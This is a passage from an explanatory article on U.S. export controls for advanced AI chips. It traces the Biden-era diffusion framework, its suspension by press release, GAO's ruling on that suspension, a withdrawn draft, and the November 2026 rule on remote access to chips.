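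The longer delay is the clearest change. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who worked on AI policy at the Pentagon under Biden, told Breaking Defense it was his "understanding" that BIS had lengthened the comment period because of industry concerns. Horowitz did not say who made the decision.

The other differences are less certain. Glueck's count of 20 countries may have included the United States, which would reduce the difference to one. He may also have misread the low-volume exception, which he complained was hard to understand.

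None of these changes can be credited to OIRA, but its influence on the content of the two rules cannot be ruled out either. BIS is not known to have published the required list of changes made during review for either the framework or the reporting proposal. It could have changed the compliance date on its own, or on instructions from the Commerce Secretary or the National Security Council.

### Was the framework rushed and secret?

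Oracle and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, attacked both the framework's content and the way the government had written it. Oracle's Glueck complained that the government had issued a rule of more than 200 pages without consultation or a comment period, days before a new administration took over. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the framework a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review", MeriTalk reported. The Semiconductor Industry Association said the government had "rushed" it out without meaningful input from industry.

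BIS wrote that the rule followed "extensive U.S. government consideration" of how advanced AI affected national security. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, also describes the framework as the product of a broad interagency process. Biden officials consulted Trump's incoming team as well, according to news reports cited in Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

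These accounts are mostly compatible. Agencies can negotiate with one another for months without consulting companies, and BIS did not say in its statement that it had consulted industry. The companies have the better argument about consultation, because BIS published no proposal and took no public comments before the rule took effect.

"Secret" is an exaggeration, since the trade groups knew enough to object in December. By January 7, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was criticizing the planned country caps by name in *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025). Glueck could list the draft's new acronyms. But companies relying on leaks could not be sure which version they were arguing against. Finkle was still describing a rule of more than 200 pages on the day BIS released a 168-page document.

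Whether the diffusion framework was rushed depends on the stage. Other agencies had six weeks or less to review it, which is short for such a complicated rule, and the approaching inauguration gave the administration an obvious reason to hurry. But BIS had hoped to issue it in December, so it came out later than planned. Some of its approach was also older, since it expanded a program for approving trusted data centers that BIS had created in October 2024.

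The procedural complaints were legally weaker. The NFTC said the rule appeared to have been developed "outside of standard rulemaking procedures", and Finkle objected to the lack of "legislative review". But export controls are exempt from the comment requirement, and Congress is entitled only to advance notice of them.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo answered the complaints by pointing to the "very long" 120-day comment period. She urged the incoming administration to make good use of that time when she spoke to reporters the day before the announcement, Breaking Defense reported. The delay let companies comment on the rule, but their comments would go to the new administration rather than the one that had written it.

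## Rescission, withdrawal and new chip controls under Trump

The Trump administration moved to rescind the diffusion framework before the comment period had closed. On May 7, 2025, eight days before exporters had to start complying, OIRA reported receiving a rescission notice from BIS, according to *BIS Sends AI Diffusion Rule Recision to OMB* (2025), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, which follows OIRA's announcements. The same day, a BIS spokesperson called the framework "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *US Preparing to Rescind, Replace AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*.

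BIS took another eighteen months to remove the framework from the Code of Federal Regulations. During that time, the framework went unenforced because of a Commerce Department press release, and BIS sent OIRA a replacement and then withdrew it.

### The 2025 rescission notice

There is no public account of how OIRA's review of the rescission ended. BIS may have withdrawn the notice, or OIRA may have cleared it and BIS left it unpublished. The framework's worldwide license requirement was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on April 17, 2026, according to GAO's legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). OIRA received the notice while Jeffrey Clark was acting administrator, but the dispute over his eligibility has no practical effect here because the notice did not lead to a published rule.

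In the spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS wrote that it intended to rescind "portions" of the framework and issue a "more streamlined" one, so it may have decided that a simple repeal would remove too much. The agenda also listed a proposed replacement rule on sharing advanced AI technology securely with trusted partners abroad, which BIS hoped to issue in August. Export Compliance Daily reported the plan on September 8, after the target month had ended.

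### How a press release suspended the framework

Commerce announced the end of the framework within a week of sending the rescission to OIRA. It released the announcement as a PDF dated May 12, in which it wrote that it had "initiated" a rescission, and as a webpage dated May 13, where it wrote "announced" instead. In both, it promised to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and to issue a replacement later.

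The instruction to Commerce's enforcement staff not to enforce the framework was the part with immediate consequences. Most requirements were due to start on May 15, so companies had nothing to undo. GAO notes that Commerce is solely responsible for investigating violations and enforcing the export regulations, so after the instruction an exporter could ignore the framework with little fear of a penalty.

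A formal rescission would have needed a legal text, publication in the Federal Register and, for a significant rule, OIRA's clearance or a waiver. Commerce's press release needed neither a legal text nor publication in the Register, and there is no sign that OIRA reviewed it. The announcement could therefore stop the framework in practice while the rescission notice was at OIRA, or wherever it went next.

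Because this shortcut left the framework in the Code, a later Commerce Secretary could have started enforcing it without writing a new rule. Companies were also unsure which parts still applied. Some provisions had restated or reinforced older BIS guidance, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a "lack of clarity" about whether those provisions remained valid.

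### GAO's decision

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announced rescission was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires an agency to send each new rule to both chambers of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject it by a special procedure.

The Act covers much more than formal regulations. It uses the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a rule, which is roughly any agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. But it excludes rules for particular parties, rules on agency management or personnel, and procedural rules that do not substantially affect outsiders.

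GAO answered on May 12, 2026, a year after the date on the PDF. It found that the planned rescission was not yet final, because Commerce still had to complete a rulemaking and the framework remained legally in effect until then. It did consider the non-enforcement policy final, because Commerce had already instructed its staff and had identified no further step, such as a draft for comment. GAO concluded that the policy was a rule and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress and the Comptroller General before it could take effect.

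Commerce had argued that the press release only began a rulemaking, relying on a test that a federal appeals court uses to decide whether an agency action is final. GAO replied that the test governs when a private party can sue, while the Congressional Review Act concerns which rules Congress can review.

Commerce also argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It cited two earlier GAO decisions, one on a Justice Department "zero-tolerance" policy for prosecuting illegal entry and the other on the end of a program that returned some migrants to Mexico while their cases were pending. GAO had found that neither policy changed anyone's underlying legal rights.

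This was the better argument, because GAO itself said the framework was still in force, so on paper exporters' duties had not changed. GAO answered that those duties no longer functioned in practice because Commerce had set aside an entire regulation for everyone it covered. GAO contrasted this with an Education Department policy that suspended some student loan penalties for twelve months. Borrowers still owed their payments, interest kept accruing, and the penalties were due to return.

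Commerce also told GAO that not enforcing the framework would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with its position that this was an internal matter.

GAO wrote in its decision that it was not aware of Commerce having taken any of the steps needed to rescind and replace the framework. According to OIRA's records, however, BIS had by then sent OIRA both a rescission and a replacement. GAO may have meant public steps, since its footnote cites the notice-and-comment procedure. But export rules are exempt from that procedure, so BIS could have published a rescission without it.

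The decision had little effect on exporters. It gave Congress grounds to treat the policy as a rule and vote on it, but did not make Commerce start enforcing the framework. It is unclear whether Commerce ever submitted the press release.

### The draft that BIS withdrew in March 2026

BIS had tried to replace the framework two months before GAO ruled. On February 26, 2026, OIRA announced that it had received a BIS draft titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) treats the draft as the framework's rulemaking under a new title. BIS withdrew it 15 days later, on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

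BIS never published the draft rule, so its contents are known only from press reports. It would have required U.S. approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that, for exports of 200,000 chips or more, foreign countries might have to invest in U.S. data centers or give security guarantees. Her report relied on a document Reuters had seen, which may not have matched the text at OIRA.

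The investment condition was a departure from Biden's diffusion framework, which had based access on a buyer's location and security standards. It would have used export licensing to attract foreign investment as well as to control where chips went. A worldwide permit requirement is closer to Biden's approach, although his framework exempted close allies from most of the restrictions. Freifeld's account suggests that the 2026 plan would have treated allies differently, but does not explain how.

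On March 5, a week into the review, Commerce posted on X that it was debating new rules and that they would not resemble Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework. People familiar with the draft told Reuters that it also seemed quite burdensome.

After the withdrawal, an administration official told Bloomberg that the rule had been a draft and that any discussions of it were preliminary. Everything OIRA reviews is a draft, but it is harder to accept that the discussions were preliminary if, as the blog reported, BIS had submitted the text as a final rule. In that case, the next step after clearance would have been to publish it, without another round of public comment.

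The reason for the withdrawal is unknown. OIRA's website listed the review as concluded and the draft as withdrawn, without explanation. Freifeld quoted an unnamed former official who said the withdrawal "likely reflects differing views within the administration" about AI dominance and national security, but this is an informed guess. Commerce's post is better evidence that the policy was unsettled, because the department publicly described a debate while its draft was already at OIRA.

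Neither source identifies who stopped the draft. The entry shows only that BIS withdrew it. For example, the Commerce Secretary might have reconsidered, another department might have objected, the White House might have ordered the withdrawal, or OIRA might have warned BIS that it would not clear the text.

The blog's author expected BIS to resubmit a revised version "sooner rather than later". The next major chip rule came eight months later and took a different approach.

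### The November 2026 chip rule

BIS published BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule that took effect the same day. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. (Readers will find "super intelligence" throughout the text where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order now requires the term.)

The rule targets companies that rent computing power they could not buy. BIS already required a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, but a Chinese company could use the same chips remotely in a data center in another country. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center providing a large amount of computing power to a company based in Macau or a country under a U.S. arms embargo, including China. The requirement applies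 wherever the data center is located, and it also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS will count data centers networked to operate as one together. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centers that already serve them above the threshold have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

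The new rule narrows a long-standing BIS position. In 2009 BIS advised that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule mainly regulates the chips, and makes the license depend on who will use them. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of existing data centers "contestable".

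The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Other provisions make it harder for chip factories and packaging firms to show that chips they handle for some foreign designers fall outside the controls.

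### What happened to the diffusion framework

The November rule formally rescinds the framework, but BIS kept parts of it. The investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) lists the deletions in detail but calls them a repeal of the entire rule. Morrison Foerster more accurately writes that BIS removed "most of" it and identifies two provisions that survive.

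| Part of the framework | Status since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| License requirement for advanced chips to every country | Removed; BIS restored the earlier country-based requirements and added five countries |
| Export control on AI model weights | Removed |
| License exceptions for allied buyers and small orders | Removed |
| License exception for advanced chip manufacturing | Kept |
| Worldwide reach of U.S. controls over certain foreign-made chips | Kept |

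BIS described these changes as formalizing a rescission it had "announced in May 2025". Ten months earlier, Commerce had told GAO that it had only started the rescission and that nothing was final. The framework remained in the Code, which supports what Commerce told GAO.

Whether the new rule loosens or tightens chip controls depends on whether it is compared with the framework as written or with actual practice. Gayed calls it one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy, which is plausible under the first comparison. But BIS had never enforced the framework, so exporters who had been ignoring it since May 2025 gained little from its repeal. Some now need licenses for sales that had not required one in practice.

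### Who wrote the November rule, and did OIRA review it?

According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule appeared days after Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive following reports about, among other things, a relationship with an associate at the Chinese company Megaspeed. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have affected the timing, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rule. The text runs to 132 pages, and Morrison Foerster writes that the industry had generally anticipated some of the changes.

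BIS (2026) was unusually open about who had shaped the rule, describing it in a press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. It did not explain why they had written an export regulation that BIS issued under its own name. BIS did not mention OIRA either, but that does not rule out a review, because Treasury and the council could have worked on the text before or during one.

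The rule's opening summary and background do not show whether OIRA reviewed it or whether the government classed it as significant. BIS normally gives that classification in a later section on rulemaking requirements. Readers can also search OIRA's website for a completed review under the rule's identification number, 0694-AK50.

The rule looks like a strong candidate for review because it restricts remote access to chips in a way BIS had not before, which seems to raise the "novel legal or policy issues" that make a rule significant. But OMB might still find it not significant, as it did with another important change, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). That January 2026 rule relaxed policy on some chip exports to China and Macau by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications.

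The November rule's exemption for U.S. companies depends on exporters filing reports, and according to Gayed, the first monthly cycle starts on December 1, 2026. A standing reporting requirement like this normally needs OIRA's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, whether or not the rule itself was significant. BIS may be relying on an approval it already held, as it planned to do for the AI developer reporting rule.
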